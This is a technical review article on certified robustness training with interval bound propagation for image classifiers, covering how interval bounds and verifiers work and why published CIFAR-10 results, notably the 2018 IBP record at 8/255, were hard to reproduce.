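# Certified robustness training with interval bound propagation: instability and disputed results, 2018 to 2026

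## What certified training is and how interval bounds are computed

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can later prove that small changes to an input leave the network's prediction unchanged. The methods respond to a weakness that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. A small, carefully chosen change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many early defences failed against stronger attacks, and some researchers turned to guarantees that hold against every possible attack of a given size.

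The most widely used method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) turned it into a working training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Its main advantage is speed. In their tests on a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with the leading certified method of the time. New methods still build on IBP, including the one in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). But IBP is hard to train stably, and several published accuracies turned out to depend on undisclosed settings or on the verification program.

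### The box of allowed perturbations

An image classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, from a list of pixel values and predicts the class with the highest logit. The perturbation radius, epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest change that an attacker may make to each input value. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the disputed numbers, contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. With a radius of 8/255, the attacker can change each number by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, independently of the others. The images that the attacker can reach form a box in 3,072 dimensions with the original at its centre. The other common datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits, with radii such as 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) and TinyImageNet (200 classes, usually with a radius of 1/255).

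The box of allowed pixel values leaves out most of what can go wrong with a photograph. For example, turning the camera by a few degrees moves many pixel values far outside it. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends this kind of threat model as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry about users who think "guaranteed" robustness means more than a certificate provides. Both views can be right, because a certificate covers only one network, one image and one radius.

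### Three accuracies and their order

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images on which a given attack finds no misclassified point in the box. Certified accuracy is the share for which a program called a verifier proves that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Papers from 2018 and 2019 usually report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

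For any one network, certified accuracy is at most adversarial accuracy, which is at most natural accuracy. A proof covers every point in the box, so no attack can succeed on an image that has one. The box also contains the unperturbed image, so any image the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports typical values for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Its network trained with MTL-IBP, a 2024 method that combines attacks with interval bounds, reached 78.82% natural, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy. The attack and the proof both failed on the 3.28% of test images that account for the difference between adversarial and certified accuracy, so it is unknown which of those images are safe.

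The order does not carry over from one network to another. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also trained a network of the same design on attacks alone. It reached 88.67% natural and 72.41% adversarial accuracy, but its certified accuracy was about zero, because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The verifier's failure does not show that the network lacks robustness, and this network may well be the more robust of the two.

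### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Robust training aims to lower the loss at the worst point of each box:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its correct class, $B_\epsilon(x)$ the box around the image and $f_\theta$ the network. The outer minimization is part of all training. Finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, and no known method does it efficiently for networks in general, so every practical method substitutes another quantity for it.

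Adversarial training uses an attack, nearly always projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the box if it has left, and repeats these steps several times. The final point is in the box, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum there. PGD training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the attack can miss images that the network misclassifies. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

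Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound. The construction starts from the logit margins $m_i = z_y - z_i$, the lead of the correct class $y$ over each other class $i$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through these margins, and it rises whenever one of them shrinks. So if $\underline{m}_i$ is a lower bound on margin $i$ that holds everywhere in the box, then

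$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits Wong and Kolter with this inequality. The right-hand side is the certified loss, which training minimises by gradient descent. The same bounds also provide the certificate, because if every $\underline{m}_i$ is positive, the correct class has the highest score at every point of the box.

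*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) works through a two-class toy network to show how much interval bounds can exaggerate the worst case. The smallest margin anywhere in the network's box is 0.3, so the network is robust, but interval bounds only establish that the margin is at least −0.6. The formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.55 for the true margin and 1.04 for the interval bound. Training on the larger loss pushes the weights towards correcting an error that the network does not make, which is one reason certified networks lose natural accuracy. Gowal and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing in the ordinary loss and by growing the radius from zero during training.

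### The IBP rules

IBP needs one rule for linear layers (convolutions count as linear) and one for activation functions.

Suppose a linear layer computes $Wh + b$, and its inputs $h$ lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and radii $r$. The outputs then lie in a box with

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason for the absolute value shows in a single neuron. If a neuron computes $2a - 3b$, and $a$ and $b$ can each move by 0.1 in either direction, the output can move by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The minus sign brings no relief, since $b$ can go down while $a$ goes up.

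The standard activation function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval $[l, u]$ gives the output interval $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. Mao, Balauca and Vechev illustrate both rules with the network $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$. The sum lies in $[-2, 2]$, and the ReLU turns that into $[0, 2]$. Therefore $y$ also lies in $[0, 2]$, which proves that it is never negative for these inputs.

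At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues directly bound the margin between the correct logit and a rival. This margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, with weights equal to the difference between two rows of the final matrix. Bounding it directly is slightly better than subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct logit's lower bound. For example, suppose the two rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1) and the two hidden neurons each have radius $r$. Bounding the logits separately gives the margin a radius of $3r + 2r = 5r$. Bounding the margin directly gives a radius of $r$, because the difference of the rows is (1, 0).

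### What the intervals lose

For a single layer, the box that IBP computes is the smallest one that contains all reachable outputs. The errors come from stacking layers. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it repeatedly to two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ of radius $\epsilon$, with no activation function in between. The first layer computes $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$. Each can move by $2\epsilon$, and IBP gets this right. The second layer computes $u + v$ and $u - v$. IBP adds the radii and arrives at $4\epsilon$ for both. But $u + v$ is just $2x_1$, and $u - v$ is $2x_2$, so the true radius is $2\epsilon$.

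IBP ignores the link between $u$ and $v$. If both inputs are centred at zero, $u$ reaches $2\epsilon$ only when $x_1 = x_2 = \epsilon$, and then $v$ is zero. The pairs $(u, v)$ that can occur form a diamond, which covers half of the square that IBP passes to the next layer. The result of $4\epsilon$ comes from a corner of the square that no input reaches.

With every further layer the IBP radius doubles, while the true radius doubles only once in two layers:

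| Layers | True radius | IBP radius | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2ε | 2ε | none |
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε | 2-fold |
| 4 | 4ε | 16ε | 4-fold |
| 10 | 32ε | 1,024ε | 32-fold |

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for networks of linear layers. The true radii come from multiplying all the weight matrices and then taking absolute values. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. With random initial weights, many of them would cancel, so IBP's bounds are very loose when training starts.

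The method can still work, because training can find weights for which the lost information hardly matters. Mao and colleagues show that for two linear layers IBP is exact if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons contribute with the same sign. The example above breaks this condition because one path from $x_2$ to $u + v$ has weight +1 and another has weight −1. Changing the −1 in the matrix to +1 makes IBP exact, at $4\epsilon$ after two layers, but both neurons then compute $x_1 + x_2$, so later layers cannot recover the difference between the inputs. Exactness also limits what larger networks can compute. If no weight is zero, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in a $d$ by $d$ product of two layers can be chosen freely, which for $d = 100$ means 199 out of 10,000.

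Trained networks do move in this direction. Mao and colleagues measure tightness, the true radius divided by the IBP radius, for very small boxes around real images. In a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, IBP training gave a tightness of 0.803 at radius 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, compared with 0.001 and 0.007 for PGD training of the same design. This adaptation has limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some datasets no network can both classify the data and be proven robust with interval arithmetic.

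### Verifiers and time limits

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe input safe. IBP is sound because its boxes contain every value that can occur. It is also incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove something true, as it does for the toy network with the margin of 0.3. Other incomplete verifiers enclose each ReLU between straight lines. A simpler set or function that encloses the true behaviour, such as these boxes or lines, is called a relaxation.

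A complete verifier decides every verification problem if it has enough time. Most current ones use branch and bound. The program first computes bounds with a fast method. If these don't decide the problem, it picks an unstable neuron, which is a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive within the box, and splits the problem in two. In one half the neuron outputs zero, and in the other it passes its input through unchanged. The neuron is linear in each half, which makes the bounds tighter. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every subproblem or found a misclassified point. With $n$ unstable neurons there can be $2^n$ subproblems, so practical runs have a time limit, and the problem remains undecided if a run reaches it.

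Researchers must choose how to count those runs. Gowal and colleagues, who used a different complete method based on integer programming, allowed ten minutes per image before falling back on a relaxation. They counted any image that was still unresolved as attackable. For one small rival network on MNIST at radius 0.3, 58 of 10,000 images timed out, which could raise the verified error by at most 0.58 percentage points. Larger networks leave more images unresolved. The organisers of an annual verifier competition accepted a benchmark of 60 test cases on networks trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 edition. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the benchmark's designers deliberately included 18 cases that α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, had not solved in 1,000 seconds.

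So the same network can have several certified accuracies. Zhang and colleagues ran three incomplete verifiers on the same IBP-trained networks: IBP itself, CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope (CAP). The last two rest on linear relaxations that are usually much tighter than intervals. The verified errors were:

| Dataset and radius | CAP | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 8.90% | 7.05% | 5.83% |
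| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.77% | 65.26% | 10.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.94% | 60.83% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.44% | 82.68% | 73.34% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, one verifier certifies about 89% of the images and another about 2% for the same network. The methods that do worse here usually give tighter bounds, but these networks are not typical. In CAP, for instance, the linear lower bound on an unstable ReLU goes below zero, so the relaxation admits negative outputs that a ReLU never produces and that intervals rule out. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports the same pattern for another relaxation, DeepZ, and concludes that training with a relaxation produces networks well suited to certification with that relaxation.

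A complete verifier removes this dependence in principle, since it can start from any bounds and keep splitting. The gain varies considerably. For the IBP-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues, switching from IBP bounds to their exact solver lowered the verified error from 55.88% to 49.98% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only from 8.21% to 8.05% on MNIST at 0.3. A paper that certifies its own network with a strong verifier and quotes another method's figure from a weak one can therefore report a lead of several points that is unrelated to training. The exact time limit seems to matter less. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, and the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy stayed the same.

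Soundness is proved for an algorithm, and the program that implements it can still contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tested five leading verifiers on problems with a known proof of robustness, and several of them wrongly reported some of the problems as non-robust. Such an error makes a network look less robust than it is. A false proof of robustness would be more serious, because certified accuracy would no longer be a guarantee.

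### Three ways to check a published result

"Reproduction" can mean different things here. The computing society ACM, in its *Artifact Review and Badging*, uses "reproducibility" when an independent group gets the same result with the authors' code and data, and "replicability" when the group gets it after developing everything itself. ACM swapped the two words in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older papers may use them the other way round, and it is safer to describe what a group did than to rely on either word.

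Running the authors' code means training again with the released program and settings, which tests whether the program produces the published figure. The rerun repeats any bugs in the code and uses any settings the paper left out. It also produces a new network, because training starts from random weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained ten networks per dataset, each from a different random seed, to measure how much their certified robustness varies, and its title describes the variance as extreme. A single rerun that lands slightly below the published number is therefore weak evidence against that number.

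Reimplementing the method means writing new code from the paper's description, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev did for CTBENCH. If the new code succeeds, it shows that the idea works without the original program. A failure is harder to interpret, because the paper may have left something out or the new code may be wrong.

Re-evaluating a released network means running a verifier on the published weights, without any training. This is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the verifier or to catch a faulty certificate, but it cannot show whether anyone could train such a network again. It also depends on the released weights being the ones used in the paper. Müller and colleagues re-evaluated a CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP, a hybrid of IBP and CROWN. With a stronger verifier, they measured a certified accuracy of 58.2% at 2/255, compared with the published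 54.0%. But the released network's natural accuracy also differed from the published figure, so some of the 4.2-point gain may come from a different set of weights.

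## The 2018 recipe and the disputed CIFAR-10 result

Two papers from 2018 established training on interval bounds. The earlier one was *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* by Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev. Abstract interpretation comes from the analysis of computer programs. The analyst runs a program on a simple shape that encloses a set of inputs, and gets back a shape that encloses every possible output. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev did this with neural networks and kept every step differentiable, so that gradient descent could adjust the weights until the final shape lay on the correct side of the decision boundary. They called each family of shapes a domain, and their box domain is the same as IBP. They also used zonotopes, which track how neurons vary together and so avoid part of the looseness that builds up when boxes pass through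 several layers.

The later paper is by Gowal and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. They acknowledged that the bounds already existed in the box domain and in a "constant verifier" that an overlapping DeepMind team had tried a few months before. Their contribution was how they trained networks with the bounds. Earlier results had suggested that better certified accuracy requires tighter bounds, which take more computation. Gowal and colleagues used about the loosest bounds available and reported lower verified errors than most of the tight methods, because training changed the networks until loose bounds were good enough. They used the computing time they saved for larger networks, larger batches and a wider search over settings. Much of the later trouble comes from that search, since other groups found the settings hard to guess.

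### From margins to a loss

Let $\mu$ and $r$ be the centre and radii of the box that IBP computes for the last hidden layer, and let $w_i$ and $b_i$ be the weights and bias that produce logit $i$. Bounding the margins directly, which merges the last layer with the comparison of classes, gives this lower bound on the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $i$:

$$\underline{m}_i = (w_y - w_i)^\top \mu + b_y - b_i - |w_y - w_i|^\top r$$

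The margins then go into a cross-entropy loss. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had instead applied a softplus loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m_i})$, to each margin separately, which gives nine terms for ten classes. If training minimises the sum of these terms, each rival class with a bad bound contributes a gradient of magnitude close to 1 with respect to its margin. Under cross-entropy, the nine magnitudes add up to less than 1, and the worst rival accounts for most of the total. This may be why Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked better on every dataset and for every network size.

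To measure both changes, they trained ten networks for each combination on MNIST at radius 0.4, a large radius chosen to push IBP to its limit. The median verified errors, all from IBP bounds, were:

| Network | Softplus | Softplus, merged layer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
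| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Merging the layer adds almost four points for the small network with softplus and almost nothing for the large one with cross-entropy. Training can apparently find weights for large networks that make the cruder bound tight even without merging. Changing the loss adds about two points or more at every network size.

### The two schedules

The full training loss mixes ordinary and certified cross-entropy:

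$$L = \kappa \, L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1 - \kappa) \, L_{\text{certified}}$$

The weight $\kappa$ (kappa) starts at 1 and falls during training, while the radius in the certified part grows from 0 to its final value. As long as the radius is 0, the two parts are the same and the network trains as usual.

On MNIST, training takes 60,000 steps, each on 100 images. The first 2,000 steps are a warm-up of ordinary training. Over the next 10,000 steps, the ramp-up, the radius and kappa change linearly to their final values. With a final radius of 0.4 and a final kappa of 0.5, the radius is 0.2 and kappa is 0.75 at step 7,000, so the certified loss has a quarter of the total weight. From step 12,000 on, the network trains at the full radius, with equal weights on the ordinary and certified losses.

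Of the two schedules, the one for the radius is indispensable. Without it, none of the networks in the ablation learned anything. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as always predicting "one" on the MNIST test set. Interval bounds are so loose in an untrained network that its certified loss at full radius is enormous and depends little on the images. Gowal and colleagues write that the radius needs careful scheduling mainly because intermediate bounds can explode in larger networks. They also suggest using tighter but slower bounds for the first stage of training, which is roughly what CROWN-IBP did a year later.

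The main text recommends a final kappa of 0.5 on all datasets, and an early version adds that this value had not been tuned much. According to the appendix of the latest version, however, the group trained with final values of both 0 and 0.5 and kept the better result. In the first version of their critical paper, Zhang and colleagues retrained IBP networks of many designs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Among the larger designs, the lowest verified error was 72.18% with a final kappa of 0 and 74.84% with 0.5. But the first of these networks misclassified 62.54% of the unperturbed images and the second 51.71%. Choosing by verified error alone would therefore favor the first network, which gains less than three points of certified accuracy but loses almost eleven points of natural accuracy.

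### Training at a larger radius than the test

A network trained for a radius of 0.4 also has certificates at 0.3, since the larger box contains the smaller one. Gowal and colleagues found that such networks often do better at the smaller radius than networks trained for it. Their MNIST result at 0.1 comes from a network trained at 0.2, and their results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all come from one network trained at 0.4. They report this in the results table.

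Zhang and colleagues suggest overfitting as the explanation. One of their MNIST networks, trained with CROWN-IBP at a radius of 0.1, had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. There were almost no training errors left to correct, so further training was no longer useful. A penalty on large weights raised the training error to 0.98% and cut the test error to 3.60%. A larger training radius plausibly also reduces overfitting, by keeping the training task hard.

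The same paper makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect, because Zhang and colleagues always used the same radius for training and testing. The last column below gives the lowest verified error they reached with the mixed loss across all their MNIST designs. Both error columns use IBP bounds.

| Test radius | Training radius, Gowal | Error, Gowal | Error when trained at the test radius, Zhang |
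|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.92% | 4.87% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.53% | 6.84% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.21% | 9.96% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 15.01% | 15.63% |

In the first three rows, the two groups are about two points apart. In the last row, where both trained at a radius of 0.4, the gap is 0.62 points. The training radius seems to account for most of the gap on MNIST, but the networks and some other settings also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

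On CIFAR-10 the larger training radius is harder to find in the paper. The second version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues notes that the 2018 networks were trained at 1.1 times the test radius, but that the original paper did not state this explicitly. The main text indeed does not. The 2019 conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, contradicts the 1.1 figure. It gives training radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and says that testing used the same values. However, the appendix in the latest version of the preprint puts the training radius for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers) 10% above the target, so a network meant for 8/255 was trained at 8.8/255.

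Either the main text or the appendix describes the training radius incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues used the appendix's value in their own later runs. Training at a larger radius is legitimate because a certificate at 8/255 is valid whatever the training radius was, although the larger radius lowers natural accuracy. However, a group that reimplements the method from the main text alone will train at the wrong radius.

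### What "fast and stable" rested on

The abstract promises "a fast and stable learning algorithm", and the headline results were large improvements:

| Dataset and radius | Best earlier verified error, as quoted | IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

The 19.32% figure comes from a method by Kai Xiao and colleagues, which trains networks to have few unstable neurons so that an exact solver can verify them. The other two earlier figures come from Wong and colleagues' convex adversarial polytope method. Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with certificates on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, after shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. Its verified error at 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Without perturbation, it misclassified 84.04% of the images.

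Some of the improvement comes from stronger verification rather than better training, because the quoted figures for Wong and colleagues rely on a weaker verifier, while the IBP figures use the exact solver. When the DeepMind group retrained Wong and colleagues' method and checked it with their own solver, the error on MNIST at 0.1 was 3.01% instead of 3.67%, which cuts IBP's lead there by almost half. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results table includes a stronger earlier result than the one used in the headline comparison. DeepMind's earlier method with learned verifiers had reached an error of 73.33%, though at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. At 2/255, IBP did worse than Wong and colleagues' method, with an error of 49.98% against their published 46.11%.

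The verified errors published by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev are also hard to compare with IBP's. They look excellent, at 3.4% on MNIST with a radius of 0.1 and 47.8% on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255. An early version of the DeepMind paper printed them beside IBP's, but the ICCV version moved them to the appendix because the two groups had normalised their images differently, so their radii were not the same. Image normalisation usually divides pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 on the normalised scale is only 0.025 on the pixel scale, and the network faces a much easier task. Gowal and colleagues write that they checked with the other group and that IBP's results are significantly better once this is taken into account. Neither group had made a mistake, but the published figures did not show the difference in radius. Zhang and colleagues still listed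 both figures in their comparison in 2019.

The evidence for stability comes from repeated runs on MNIST, where ten large networks trained with different random seeds followed similar curves. In the ablation at radius 0.4, the interquartile range of verified error was 0.74 points for the ten large networks and 3.5 points for the small ones. That is decent evidence for MNIST, but CIFAR-10 is much harder. The stability claim also covers only the complete recipe, since the ICCV paper warns that "blindly" using interval bounds gives unstable training. The claim is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' statement that training on IBP bounds alone often diverges. The open question in 2019 was how carefully one has to choose the schedules, and the two groups gave quite different impressions of this.

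### CIFAR-10 at 8/255, version by version

The dispute is about a single cell of the results table. The MNIST errors are the same in all versions of the paper. The CIFAR-10 errors are not. An early version reports 72.91% at 8/255, and the later preprint and the ICCV paper report 67.96%. Both figures come from the exact solver with its fallback to a relaxation. The training behind them changed as well:

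| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 350 | 3,200 |
| Images per step | 50 | 1,600 |
| Training steps | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| Warm-up | 10 epochs | 160 epochs |
| Ramp-up | 150 epochs | 1,600 epochs |
| Last hidden layer, large network | 200 neurons | 512 neurons |
| Natural error | 47.91% | 50.51% |
| Error under PGD | 64.53% | 65.23% |
| Verified error | 72.91% | 67.96% |

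The later network saw about nine times as many images, on 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which few university groups could afford to use for that long. The last three rows show that verified error fell by five points, yet the network makes slightly more mistakes than its predecessor on unperturbed images and under attack. The later network is therefore hardly more robust as measured by PGD, but its robustness is easier to prove. The share of images on which neither the attack nor the proof succeeds dropped from 8.4% to 2.7%.

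The result at 2/255 also improved between versions, from 56.30% to 49.98%. Nobody seems to have disputed that figure, perhaps because IBP was behind its rivals at 2/255.

In June 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote that people considered the best CIFAR-10 result hard to reproduce. They put the "practically reproducible" error at about 71% to 72%, citing a comment in the first issue thread of DeepMind's public code repository. The explanation at this stage was computing power, because the best result needed 3,200 epochs on 32 TPUs and a finely tuned schedule. This is consistent with the appendix of the latest DeepMind preprint, which reports an error of 71.70% after 350 epochs, the length of the early runs, with batches of 50.

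The second version of the critical paper gives another explanation. According to a footnote that cites direct communication with Gowal and colleagues, the 2018 group reached its best result with an extra PGD loss. Without it, the verified error is 72.91% with the exact solver and 73.52% with IBP bounds, compared with 67.96% and 68.44% for the record network. The extra loss would therefore lower the verified error by about five percentage points, about as much as the whole improvement from the early version to the later one.

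These are the figures in circulation for what papers usually call "IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255":

| Verified error | Checked with | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 67.96% | exact solver | later preprint and ICCV paper |
| 68.44% | IBP | the same network |
| 71.70% | not stated | appendix of the latest preprint, for 350 epochs |
| 71% to 72% | not stated | critical paper, first version, citing the issue thread |
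| 72.91% | exact solver | early preprint; also the footnote, for training without the PGD loss |
| 73.52% | IBP | the footnote, for training without the PGD loss |
| 72.68% | IBP | re-run with a changed schedule |

### The missing PGD loss

With an extra PGD loss, the total also includes the network's loss at the worst point the attack finds. Later methods such as MTL-IBP deliberately combine attacks with interval bounds, but that combination is a different method from the one in the paper. The loss printed in the later preprint and in the ICCV paper has two parts, ordinary and certified. The training appendix mentions PGD only for testing and for the adversarially trained networks in the comparison. These papers give neither the weight of the extra term nor the number of attack steps.

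This omission has larger consequences than any of the other differences. Someone who followed the published description, with the right radius and all 3,200 epochs, would still have trained with a different loss. The omission also affects the claim that IBP training is fast. On the small MNIST network, an epoch of adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP. If the CIFAR-10 record needed an attack on every image, the attack may have taken most of the time in each training step.

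The omission does not affect the certificate. Verification uses only the trained weights, so a network with a verified error of 67.96% has that error whichever loss was used to train it. The corrections concern how to train such a network, and nothing in them suggests that the network failed to reach the published figure.

It is less clear that the PGD loss explains all five points. The footnote's 72.91% matches the error in the early version of the paper to the second decimal, so it probably comes from the same network. If so, the comparison does not isolate the PGD loss, because training length, batch size and the width of the last hidden layer also changed, and possibly the training radius. The appendix attributes much of the gain to the long schedule, with an error of 71.70% after 350 epochs and 67.96% after 3,200. That leaves only about 1.2 points between the early result and the short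 run of the later recipe. Both explanations can be true if the short run already included the PGD loss, or if the loss helps only in long training. The published material does not show which is the case. It is also a little odd that the error under PGD rose slightly in the network supposedly trained against PGD, although the other changes could be hiding an effect of the loss.

The footnote is more credible than a critic's remark normally would be, because two of the 2018 paper's authors also signed the paper that contains it. The first version of that later paper had six authors from universities. The second version added Sven Gowal and Robert Stanforth of DeepMind, the 2018 paper's first and third authors, and notes that its lead author, Huan Zhang, did part of the work during an internship at DeepMind. The latest version of the 2018 paper still gives the two-part loss, so someone who reads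 only that paper will not find the correction.

### Exact errors against interval errors

In the first critical version, Zhang and colleagues compared their networks' verified errors, computed using IBP bounds, to errors that Gowal and colleagues had computed using the exact solver. The solver can only lower the verified error, so the comparison favours the older networks.

The solver hardly matters at 8/255, where it improves the record network by only 0.48 points, but at 2/255 it reverses the result. With IBP bounds, the best IBP network that Zhang and colleagues retrained with the mixed loss has a verified error of 54.56%, against 55.88% for the published network. The solver lowers the published network's error to 49.98%, which makes the retrained network look more than four points worse. The retrained network has a higher error on unperturbed images, however, at 40.32% against 29.84%.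 Zhang and colleagues trained it with their own code, and they stress that their results need only one consumer graphics card.

All the figures in this comparison are correct, but "verified error" has two meanings. The 2018 paper gives both values for each of its networks in a table on the tightness of IBP, and the second critical version uses the IBP values. However, it gives the IBP-verified error on MNIST at 0.3 as 8.55%, while the ICCV paper has 8.21%. The texts don't explain this difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

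Accounting for the verifier and kappa makes the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 harder to match. The retrained network closest to it in natural error (51.71% against the record's 50.51%) had a verified error of 74.84%, which is 6.4 points above the record's 68.44% on the same kind of bounds. The retrained network with the lower verified error, 72.18%, achieved it by giving up natural accuracy.

### The re-run in the original code

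For the second version, Zhang and colleagues also re-ran the IBP baseline in DeepMind's code base, with the long CIFAR-10 schedule on 32 TPU cores, so neither a faulty reimplementation nor a lack of computing power can explain a difference. The MNIST results matched the published ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the group changed the schedule and lowered the IBP-verified error without the PGD loss from 73.52% to 72.68%.

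The results that reproduced are the ones that never changed between versions of the paper. For CIFAR-10, the re-run supports the footnote's main point that plain IBP with a generous budget reaches about 73%, not close to 68.44%. It also casts some doubt on the idea that long training alone produced the record. It does not directly test the effect of the PGD loss, which would require two runs that differ only in that loss. The 0.84-point change from adjusting the schedule is small enough that a different random seed might have contributed to it.

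The size of CROWN-IBP's improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Its verified error of 66.94% in the same paper is 1.5 points lower than the record network's, 5.7 points lower than the re-run's and 6.6 points lower than the footnote's figure for plain IBP. The two larger gains are the appropriate measure of what tighter bounds early in training add to IBP as the 2018 paper describes it. The 1.5-point gain over the record network, which used a PGD loss, is the fair one for judging which known recipe produced the best certified network at the time.

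## 2019: measuring the instability and tightening the early bounds

In 2019 evidence of instability in IBP training was mostly anecdotal. Zhang and colleagues measured it on dozens of networks in the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP. The paper was posted in June, revised in November and presented at ICLR 2020. They attribute the instability to loose interval bounds at the start of training, which make the certified loss hard to reduce. CROWN-IBP therefore uses tighter bounds while the perturbation radius grows and gradually replaces them with plain interval bounds.

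### One backward pass from the margins

The method starts with an ordinary IBP pass, which gives an interval $[l, u]$ for the input $z$ of every ReLU. A ReLU whose interval lies on one side of zero is linear there and needs no approximation. For an unstable neuron, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with slope $\alpha$, which is 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and 0 otherwise. This choice gives the smaller gap between the lower line and the ReLU.

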